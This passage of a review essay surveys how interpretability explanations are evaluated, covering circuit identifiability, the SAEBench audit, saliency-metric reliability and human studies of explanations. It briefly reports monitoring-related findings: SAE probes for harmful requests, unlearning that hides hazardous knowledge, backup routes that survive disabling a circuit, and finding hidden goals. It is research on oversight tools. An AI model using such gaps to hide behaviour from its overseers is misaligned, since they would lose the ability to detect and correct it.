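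A comparison with random networks, as in the dead-salmon test, would rule out the most flexible maps but wouldn't establish how flexible a map should be. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, so a linear map can miss real steps. Allowing more flexible maps, however, risks finding steps that the network doesn't perform.

### Do large models have the same problem?

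Small networks that compute logic gates differ greatly from language models, and nobody can check every circuit in a language model. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) instead checked every subset of a small group of neurons. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate step is Simba, and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question about the intermediate step alone.

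In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate step ("Simba") above the correct answer. Twelve random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz next tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer. It would therefore be misleading to claim that "these 12 neurons" produce the answer, since different parts of the group can have the same effect.

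Such alternatives were common when the model had only a small preference for the correct answer (13 of 15 cases) and less common when it had a large one (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. It suggests that some of the alternatives exist because the model was nearly undecided, so that many small changes could alter its answer. A list of those changes explains little about how the model reached that answer.

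Studies of whole circuits also suggest that one behaviour can have several equally good explanations. Yavuz cites *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), in which Chen, Jin and colleagues found sparse circuits in large language models that differed in structure but reproduced the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports interchangeable circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Its title suggests a milder reading, that a search program run on slightly different inputs samples different circuits from a set that all do the same job.

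The answer also depends on the size of the parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined five language models and found that circuits made of whole components, such as feed-forward steps, were consistent within a task but largely the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks but also varied within a task.

Two circuits for the same task can differ and both be right. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different versions of one task could share few connections and work poorly on each other's examples. The model may use different methods for different examples, in which case it is a mistake to look for one circuit for the whole task.

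### Two paths to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reduces the problem to a network with two internal parts, A and B. The input X is 0 or 1. Each part copies X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. When X is 1, both parts are 1, so removing just one of them leaves the output at 1.

There are four possible circuits: A alone, B alone, both, or neither. To test a circuit, an analyst sets every part outside it to 0 and compares its output with the network's. The first two rows of this table show that test:

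| Situation | Network | A alone | B alone | A and B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X = 0, but someone sets A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X = 0, but someone sets B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three circuits pass the first two rows. If we prefer the smallest circuit, two remain, one with only A and one with only B. We have no basis for choosing between them, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. Worse, this preference rules out the third circuit, the only one that is right in all four rows.

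The last two rows show which explanation is right because, unlike the earlier rows, they show what happens when a part takes a value it would not normally have for that input. These are interchange interventions, since 1 is the value that A and B take when X is 1.

### Explanations as answers to declared questions

The paper builds a general framework on its view of explanations as surrogates that answer questions about a network. It asks researchers to declare three things: which questions count and how often each comes up, which explanations they allow, and how they measure error. The score of an explanation e is then

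L(e) = the average, over the questions q, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the error. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one allowed candidate has the lowest score, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. If even the lowest score is high, none of the allowed explanations is any good.

Many existing tests fit this pattern. For a linear probe, the questions are which label goes with which activations, the allowed explanations are linear formulas, and the error is the share of wrong labels. For a circuit, the allowed explanations are subsets of the network, and the questions are what the output would be with everything else removed. The framework also makes it easier to see when an explanation doesn't address the question. The applicant in the table of loan models asks what a small rise in income would do, while a Shapley value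 measures how much income contributes to the gap between the model's output and a baseline.

The paper gives two causes for ties between explanations. One is too little evidence (underspecification), which mainly affects methods that only observe the network. The two surrogates for the bank's model in the first section are an example, since missed payments and renting predicted the decisions almost equally well. The paper also attributes to underspecification the cases in which researchers altered an explanation without changing the model's prediction. The paper's remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for example by keeping probes simple.

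The other cause is overdetermination, where more than one cause is sufficient to produce the behaviour, as in the network with parts A and B. It mainly affects methods that intervene. The remedy is to ask more questions. Extra questions can rule out explanations that had fitted perfectly but can never add new ones, so asking fewer questions cannot make an explanation unique.

Neither remedy is certain to work. In the bank example, a rule that surrogates may use only one variable would still allow one based on missed payments and another based on renting, and a stricter rule might exclude the wrong one. Extra interventions work in the small network because its makers know where the two paths are. In a large network, a backup path may operate only in some contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions will reveal it. Interchange interventions also left 159 candidates in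 the XOR network.

Observing and intervening are not fully separate either. Alignment maps are part of an intervention method, but they were informative in Sutter and colleagues' experiments because of a limit on which maps were allowed. When candidate explanations are still tied, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of whichever one the search program returned.

### Is there one true explanation?

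Some researchers hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that the task is to find it. The example with two paths partly supports them, because there is a fact about how that network works and the right questions reveal it. Gao and colleagues' circuit for nested lists, described earlier, also predicted mistakes that a rival account might not have predicted. The dead-salmon paper does not reject this realist view, but argues that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so identifiability matters even more to a realist than to anyone else.

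Others would choose the simplest of the tied explanations, as scientists often do. The framework allows this, either as a limit on which explanations are allowed or as a preference among them. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. Preferring simplicity is riskier when a network has redundancy, because a network with a backup is less simple than the same network without one.

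Pragmatists care less about whether an explanation is unique. They consider an explanation good enough if it lets people predict or control the model, so they accept two explanations that do this equally well. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. The dead-salmon paper is also pragmatic about which questions to ask, but maintains that once researchers have fixed the questions, the answers are right or wrong. It adds that a measure of usefulness still needs a null model.

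How much it matters that two explanations are equally good depends on what someone plans to do with them. Suppose a model can reach a harmful output by either of two routes, A and B. Knowing either route is enough to predict when the output will appear. But if an engineer knows only about A and disables it, the model will still produce the output through B.

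## How are the measures of explanation quality checked, and where does the checking stop?

Nobody knows the true explanation of what a large network does, so researchers rank explanation tools by proxy metrics, such as how fast the output falls when they delete the highlighted pixels. These metrics can be wrong. In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) trained a small decision tree to identify which of 12 copyists wrote a sample of a medieval Bible, and they could read the correct explanation directly from the tree. They then ran LIME on one sample, first with the ordinary data and then after setting three randomly chosen inputs to an impossible value. One of the altered inputs was the distance between columns, which the tree uses, and LIME got the direction of some effects wrong after the change. Yet LIME's measure of its own fit rose from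 0.13 to 0.39, so a user who relied on it would have picked the worse explanation.

### Early checks on saliency metrics

A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) could not test validity because they did not know the correct saliency maps. They could test reliability, which a metric needs in order to be valid.

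They borrowed a statistic from psychology and treated each picture as a judge that ranks the saliency methods:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement between pictures) / (disagreement expected by chance)

α ranges from 0 for random rankings to 1 when every picture produces the same ranking. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. On 10,000 small photographs, the highest value for any metric was 0.48, so the method with the best average score could easily be a poor choice for a particular picture.

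The deletion test also gave opposite rankings depending on the order of deletion. Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with the average colour. Gradients multiplied by the input ranked first when they started with the most relevant pixels, and last when they started with the least relevant. An edge detector, which ignores the network, did best in the second version. It gives low scores to large plain areas, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information. The experiment used one network and one dataset, so it shows that metrics can fail this way but not how often they do.

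Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, proposed a general procedure for checking metrics, called MetaQuantus. They cannot know the right score for an explanation, but they control the picture and the network, so they know roughly how a good metric should react when either changes. A small disturbance that leaves the predicted class unchanged should barely affect the scores or the ranking of explanation methods. A large disturbance that changes the predicted class should lower the scores. MetaQuantus averages four results, shown here for three metrics in one of the tests on ImageNet photographs:

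| Metric | Scores stable after small disturbance | Scores shift after large one | Ranking stable after small one | Scores fall after large one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping (a deletion test) | 0.515 | 1.000 | 0.719 | 0.863 | 0.774 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.497 | 0.586 | 0.329 | 0.546 | 0.490 |
| Pointing Game | 0.868 | 0.102 | 0.935 | 0.026 | 0.483 |

The Pointing Game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. If the object fills most of the picture, even a scattered attribution map will usually pass, which may be why the metric hardly reacts to large disturbances. Faithfulness Correlation compares attributions with the effect of removing pixels. When it was used to rank three explanation methods, only about a third of the ranks stayed the same after a small disturbance, which is how often two random orderings of three items would agree on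 average.

The procedure has a flaw. The first column is an average p-value from a test of whether the scores changed. When two sets of scores differ only by random noise, p-values average about 0.5, so a sound metric would get about 0.5 in this column, not the 1 that the procedure treats as ideal. Hedström and colleagues also stress that a metric can pass their tests without being valid.

### When two sound metrics disagree

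When two metrics rank explanations in opposite orders, neither is necessarily faulty. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because turning it into a metric requires choosing which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

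Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant because of missed payments, a low income and a short job history. One explanation names missed payments and another names income:

| Facts the model receives | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 |
| All except missed payments | 0.5 |
| All except income | 0.8 |
| Missed payments only | 0.3 |
| Income only | 0.5 |

Comprehensiveness, the drop when the named fact is removed, is 0.4 for missed payments and 0.1 for income. Higher is better, so missed payments score better on this metric. Sufficiency, the drop when only the named fact is kept, is 0.6 for missed payments and 0.4 for income. Lower is better here, so income scores better. Both calculations are correct, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between these two metrics and a third.

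They conclude that the setting must justify the choice of metric. American lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons with a version of Shapley values. The legal setting justified some of the choices in the procedure but left others open. This account explains some disagreements between metrics, but it does not justify using a metric that produces different results for the same question.

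### The SAEBench audit

Developers of SAEs compare their designs using a standard set of tests called SAEBench. A new design often wins by a small margin, and later work builds on the winner. In May 2026, Chanin audited six of these tests. Counting their various settings and basic measures such as reconstruction error, they produce 34 scores.

Two of the tests remove N entries, usually 10, from the SAE's dictionary and measure the effect on probes. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers train a probe to recognise a profession from biographies in which, say, all the doctors are men, so the probe can rely on gender. They then remove the N entries most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they train a probe for each of several professions and remove the N entries that most damage one probe. The score is the damage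 to that probe minus the average damage to the others.

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.93 × s before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

| Test | Average score | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 5 entries | 0.800 | 0.008 |
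| Automatic labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 entry | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 entries removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 entries removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 entries removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Sae-probes is a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, which probably helps explain its low noise. For TPP with 50 entries removed, the smallest significant difference is almost as large as the score itself.

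He then trained four SAEs of clearly different designs and tested 28 snapshots of each. Most scores improved over training, but TPP and SCR got worse when measured with 500 entries removed, so barely trained SAEs scored better than finished ones. TPP improved over training when up to 10 entries were removed, but got worse with 50 or more. SCR got worse even at its usual setting for two of the four SAEs.

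A falling score is a warning sign but does not prove that the metric is wrong. Training might make an SAE worse at separating concepts even while its reconstructions improve, as happened on some tests of natural language autoencoders. To settle this, Chanin needed SAEs whose quality he knew. He trained 35 of them, each with 4,096 entries, on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. He measured their true quality by how closely the entries matched the features, and calculated how well each test's ranking correlated with it:

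| Test | Fewest entries | Middle setting | Most entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 entries used) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features. SCR at its usual setting ranked this SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The evidence on TPP is more mixed. TPP was unrelated to true quality at its usual setting. It correlated fairly well with true quality when 500 entries were removed, although TPP fell at this setting during training on a real model. TPP also tracked quality better when the test concerned features that the SAEs had no room to learn, which suggests that it measures something other than true quality.

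Developers more often compare small variations of one design, so Chanin trained four such variants three times each. Only 7 of the 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measure basic properties such as reconstruction error. For nine scores, a different variant ranked first in each of the three training runs. The rankings from different metrics had an average correlation of 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Each individual correlation is rough because each ranking includes only four SAEs.

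Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable of the tests and recommends avoiding TPP and SCR. But when he shuffled the dictionary so that its entries had the wrong directions, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881. Sparse probing and the automatic label score barely changed either, because all three depend only on when entries activate. TPP and SCR did detect the fault, with scores that fell to about zero. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, recommend testing the parts of an explanation system separately as well as together. This matters for an SAE because its encoder can work even when its dictionary is wrong.

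### Comparing SAEs with human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used human labels as the standard for SAEs trained on image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. One of their datasets contains bird photographs that people labelled with attributes such as "striped belly". For each attribute, a program looks for up to three dictionary entries that together are active on the photographs with that label. The match score is high if the entries miss few of these photographs and are active on few others.

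An entry might match "striped belly" only because striped birds tend to sit on reeds. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, and checked the results by hand. They calculate

score = (change in entries for the added attribute) − (change in entries for the removed one)

Suppose they change solid bellies to striped ones in 100 pictures. If 60 more pictures then activate the "striped" entries and 50 fewer activate the "solid" entries, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1.

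Klotz and colleagues tested their two scores and three existing metrics on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. Only their two scores clearly separated the trained SAEs from the untrained SAE and the random activations on both image collections. One existing metric did so on one collection, and another hardly changed. The third, which measures whether similar pictures stay close together, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair because two of the existing metrics were designed for single entries, and the researchers averaged them over whole SAEs.

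The two new scores also moved in opposite directions for one SAE design, where larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better but responded less well to the edited pictures. A larger dictionary has more candidates that can match a label by luck, and even untrained SAEs got better match scores as they grew.

Researchers can use human labels to check whether an SAE has found concepts that people use, but an SAE would get no credit for correctly isolating one of the invisible patterns behind adversarial examples. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the quality and detail of the annotations limit their scores.

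Other researchers check their measures against ratings from language models. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) proposes a metric for explanations of language models' errors and supports it mainly by showing that its scores correlate strongly with the ratings of language-model judges. It also reports a small informal study of people. The correlation shows that the metric and the judges rate explanations similarly, but both may be measuring plausibility unless the judges can tell what happened inside the model.

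### If every check needs a check

This chain suggests a sceptical argument. An explanation from an opaque tool is justified only if a trustworthy test supports it. The test is trustworthy only if another test supports it, and so on. Nobody can complete an endless series of tests, so no such explanation is justified.

The argument is too broad, since it would also rule out thermometers and microscopes. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) points out that scientists can make little progress without instruments, though it also argues that a system's reliability is harder to assess when the system is harder to interpret. The argument's weak premise is that each test is as doubtful as the thing it tests. A chain of tests can end at something people can establish without another opaque tool.

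Expert judgement is one possible check on these measures. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) treats trusted experts in a field as a critical reality check, but warns that they can't review everything AI systems produce. Their expertise also doesn't tell them how a network reached its answer. A radiologist can judge whether a shadow on a scan is a good reason for a diagnosis, but not whether the network relied on it.

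### Answers known by construction

The philosopher Ian Hacking discussed a similar problem with microscopes in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). People cannot check a microscope by looking at a cell with the naked eye, but they can draw a grid with labelled squares, shrink it photographically until it is invisible, and make the tiny grid in metal. If the microscope then shows the same grid with the same labels, it is hard to believe that they were produced by the microscope itself.

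Chanin's perfect SAE plays the same role. He set its entries to the true features himself, so no further metric is needed to show that they match. SCR ranks this SAE low, which is strong evidence against SCR, at least on activations of that kind.

The comparison is weaker when a tool passes. A microscope's optics work the same way on a metal grid and a cell, but no known law guarantees that a network stores a planted fact the way it stores what it learns in ordinary training. Small changes to an artificial test can also matter. Across variants of the same synthetic model, SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Tomsett and colleagues first tried artificial pictures with known saliency maps, but the results did not carry over to more complex models. Hedström and colleagues add that a planted label may not match what the network uses.

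Physicists had a dispute of this kind in the 1970s, which the sociologist Harry Collins describes in *Changing Order* (1985). Joseph Weber reported gravitational waves far stronger than theory predicted, and other groups failed to find them. Physicists couldn't tell whether a detector worked without knowing whether it should detect waves, and they couldn't know that without a working detector. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. Critics tried to get around it by sending artificial pulses into the detectors, and Weber's analysis picked up the pulses less well than the critics' did. He replied that real waves might not resemble the pulses. Defenders of an explanation tool can likewise argue that planted facts may not resemble real ones, but this is reasonable only if they can specify the difference and test it.

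### Agreement between methods that fail differently

Hacking also noted that small dense bodies in blood platelets show up under both electron and fluorescence microscopes. The two instruments work by different physical processes, so they are very unlikely to produce the same false image.

In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) apply this reasoning to explanation methods. Suppose two methods each pick the most important of ten inputs and are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong inputs, they agree on the right input in 64% of cases and on the same wrong one in about 0.4%, so when they agree, they are wrong less than 1% of the time. But if both make the same mistakes on the same cases, they always agree and are still wrong 20% of the time.

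Many explanation methods are closer to the second case. LIME and Kernel SHAP, for example, usually agree about photographs, but they work in nearly the same way. If the network reacts strangely to missing patches, both will give misleading explanations. Schuster and Boge accept that all the methods may agree on a wrong explanation. They therefore count agreement between methods as support only if each method gives consistent explanations across comparable uses. This doesn't fully solve the problem, since a method can be consistently wrong.

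Disagreement between explanation methods is also harder to interpret than disagreement between microscopes. Two conflicting images of a platelet cannot both be right, because the platelet has one structure. But a network may have two routes to the same answer, and two methods that each find one of them would disagree without either being wrong.

### Predicting and changing behaviour

Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuition and called for clear hypotheses that experiments could refute. A prediction about a model's behaviour is one such hypothesis. If an explanation implies that a model will fail on long nested lists, anyone can test this by giving the model such lists, without using a metric of explanation quality.

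Collins contrasts the gravitational-wave dispute with the building of a new type of laser. Nobody argued for long about whether a laser worked, because a working one could burn concrete. Explanation tools can be tested in a similarly public way by using them to predict a model's output. Researchers who study networks also have one advantage over physicists, in that they can copy a model, rerun it on exactly the same input and change a single number inside it.

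*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a demanding version of the test. Researchers who claim to understand part of a network would use their explanation to write its weights by hand, then replace the original part with the handwritten one. If the network then behaved differently, the explanation or the handwritten weights would contain an error.

This way of ending the chain of checks also has limits. Several incompatible explanations can predict the same outputs, and an intervention can push a network into a state it never normally reaches. A correct prediction is weak evidence if people could have made it without the tool. Success applies only to the kinds of behaviour that researchers have tested.

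### Starting from an imperfect standard

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists came to trust thermometers with no prior standard to check them against. They couldn't test whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter without already having a reliable way to measure temperature. In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault instead tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well. This was a good reason to prefer the air thermometer, though it did not prove that it was correct. Chang argues that science often progresses by using an imperfect standard to build a better one.

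Like Regnault's test, Chanin's repeated runs favour one instrument over others without proving it right. Replacing 5 probing datasets with 113 is an improvement of the kind Chang describes. But thermometers measured a single quantity, and different types came to agree closely. If Shanklin and colleagues are right, explanation quality is several quantities, and SAE metrics hardly agree on similar SAEs. Developers also select SAE designs for their scores, which can favour designs that exploit a metric's faults, a problem thermometry did not have.

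Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that explanations can provide justified scientific understanding even if they only approximate a model's behaviour. This is plausible when people know how large the error may be. A thermometer that may be wrong by two degrees is good enough for an oven but not for a patient with a fever. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report a range of explanations compatible with the evidence, as a clinical trial reports a margin of error. The paper also notes that some comparisons with null models, such as randomly rotating the activations at one layer, need at most one run of the network. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) assigns an error figure to each condition that an explanation of a network's steps should meet, and calculates these figures for two small models, one trained on a logic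 problem and the other on modular addition.

Such figures are much harder to obtain for large models. Chanin's thresholds measure the random noise in a score, but he acknowledges that a metric that passes all his checks may still be biased on real language models, and nobody can measure that bias without knowing the true features.

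## Do explanations help the people and organisations that use them?

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still be useless to the person who reads it, who may lack the time to study it or already know everything in it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted tests of explanations into three levels, according to whether they involve people and a real task:

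| Level | People | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | experts in the field | real, or part of a real one | Doctors diagnose patients with and without explanations |
| Human-grounded | anyone | simplified | People read an explanation and predict the model's output |
| Functionally-grounded | none | a formal score | A program counts the rules in a list |

Most of the tests in earlier sections belong to the third level. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such tests most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the type of model, when a method is immature, or when an experiment on people would be unethical. For the first level, they recommend comparing a method's explanations with ones written by people, but few researchers do this.

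### Spotting a bad model

The paper that introduced LIME includes a well-known study with people. People often retell it as though LIME had uncovered an accidental fault, but Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow:

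| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway, and no comparison group looked again without explanations. The fault was also easy to see in a highlighted patch. More importantly, the students judged only a bad classifier, so the study could not show whether the explanations lowered trust in a bad model more than in a good one, as useful explanations should.

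In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists look for common problems in a dataset and model using either SHAP or an explainable boosting machine, the additive model with a curve for each input. They also surveyed 197 data scientists. To plant one of the problems, the researchers replaced some high earners' ages with the average age, 38, which created a spike at 38 in the model's curve for income. Some participants saw the spike and accepted it or found a reason for it. Kaur and colleagues concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

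The boosting machine's curve was faithful, since the model did treat 38 as special, but the reader did not ask why. This matters for Rudin's argument that organisations should use transparent models, because she expects part of the benefit to come from people noticing faults.

### Simple models and large mistakes

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested that benefit directly in a series of experiments. The 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its weights as well or only the inputs and the prediction. The models gave practically the same predictions, so any difference in people's estimates came from the presentation.

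People who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely when that would have improved their estimates. The model priced some unusual apartments far too high, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected these mistakes less than people who could not. The researchers suspect that the weights overloaded participants with information, so they paid less attention to the apartment.

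The participants were members of the public recruited online, so experienced valuers might have done better. Predicting a model's output is one of the simplified tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest. Researchers often treat this ability as the same as noticing errors, but here an improvement in prediction came with a decline in noticing errors.

### Fraud analysts

Studies with real experts on real tasks are rare because experts are expensive. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports one in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed 1,300 of an online retailer's transactions. About half were fraudulent, and the retailer's model had given them all borderline scores. The analysts first saw only the details of each transaction, then the details and the model's score, and finally also an explanation listing the six inputs that contributed most to the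 score. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method designed for ensembles of decision trees.

| Information shown | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments rejected | Seconds per decision | Agreement between analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 | 0.41 |
| With score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 | −0.02 |
| With score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 | 0.53 |
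| With score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 | 0.30 |
| With score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 | 0.15 |

In the last column, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With the score, the analysts worked faster, but their accuracy fell to barely better than a coin toss. Explanations appeared to recover most of the lost accuracy, but the analysts were still most accurate without the model's help.

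Only some of these differences are reliable. The analysts were significantly faster when they had the score, whether or not they also had explanations. The loss of accuracy from adding the score had a p-value of 0.08, which counts as significant only because Jesus and colleagues set their threshold at 10% instead of the usual 5%. The gain from adding explanations to the score was not significant. The stages also came in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. Every transaction was a borderline case, so the model's score was not very informative. It might have helped more with clear cases, which the analysts do not normally see.

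The analysts agreed with each other most when they used LIME, but they rated it worst for helping them decide quickly. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 inputs across all its explanations, and one input appeared in nearly 90% of the explanations. Analysts who see much the same explanation every time may well give similar answers, in which case their agreement would be a poor sign of quality. The agreement result is also based on only about an eighth of the transactions.

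### Do people and AI decide better together?

The fraud study was small, but larger bodies of evidence suggest the same. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in which people worked with an AI system. On average, the person and the system together did worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the system provided explanations made no significant difference.

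Explanations can help on some tasks even when their average effect is near zero. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies to find out when they help. It estimated how well people could have decided with the best possible use of what they saw, and compared this with how well they did decide. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when the task was to spot fake hotel reviews. Explanations barely helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because the explanations contained little information that people had not already used.

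The difference makes sense because most readers can tell whether a review is positive without having "excellent" highlighted, but few know which words indicate a fake review. An explanation can point out evidence they would have missed. In both tasks, the texts contained enough unused evidence to raise accuracy roughly 10% to 15% above what people achieved with the AI's prediction alone.

Practice may matter too, because people who never find out whether their decisions were right have little chance to learn what a misleading explanation looks like. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to learning, and identifies ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task.

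Language models can now write explanations in fluent prose, and one worry is that a convincing explanation makes people follow the AI when they should overrule it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared neutral explanations, persuasive explanations of two strengths, and the AI's prediction alone. With the prediction alone, 24 of 80 participants were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar with neutral explanations and lower with both persuasive kinds. These comparisons were exploratory, but they are consistent with the worry.

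*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) reports a trial with a better result. People had to decide whether a person or an AI had written a text, which they normally do little better than chance. The researchers collected people's decisions, trained a model to simulate them, and used the simulator to train a language model to write more helpful explanations. Readers of these explanations were right 63.8% of the time. Five other kinds of explanation helped people recognise human writing, but none raised their accuracy on AI-written texts above 50%.

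The researchers also had a language model make the decisions instead of people. With the original explanations, the model was right 76.4% of the time, while people were close to chance. The researchers suspect that the model could already recognise AI writing without the explanations. Developers who test explanations on language models to save money could therefore greatly overestimate how much the explanations help people.

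This kind of training rewards explanations for being useful, not for being faithful, so an auditor could not rely on them.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Engineers use explanation tools to build and repair models, and they can compare a new tool with a simpler one on the same job. SAEs have done poorly in many of these comparisons.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on using SAEs to detect harmful requests to a language model. The team expected a classifier built from a few readable SAE entries to handle unfamiliar kinds of request better than an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. A probe using only the best SAE entry could not fit its training data, and one using about 20 entries did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

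Part of the reason seems to be that SAE reconstructions lose some information. The team found that linear probes trained on reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar requests than probes trained on the original activations.

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison the same year on 113 classification datasets, the collection that Chanin later found to be the most reliable SAE test. They concentrated on conditions where SAEs might have an advantage, such as few examples, wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes won on some datasets, but with 113 datasets, any reasonable method will win a few by luck. They therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods improved the set's overall results, and found no way to make it do so consistently. SAEs also helped them find mislabelled data and misleading cues, but simpler methods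 found similar things.

The result was similar for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, asking for the behaviour in the prompt beat every steering method, and SAEs were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used an even simpler unit, single neurons, which need no extra training or labelled examples. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers but better than keyword searches, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped to show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A score on harmful questions could easily miss this practical finding,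 because a model fails the questions whether the knowledge is hidden or missing.

### The case for judging tools by their usefulness

Results like these changed what some researchers work on. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. For much of 2024, the team had judged improvements to SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations for a given number of active entries, but nobody knew what a lower but still substantial error meant for how SAEs could be used. The team says it learned far more from testing the tools on tasks with measurable results, such as finding a hidden goal or predicting which change to a prompt would stop a bad behaviour.

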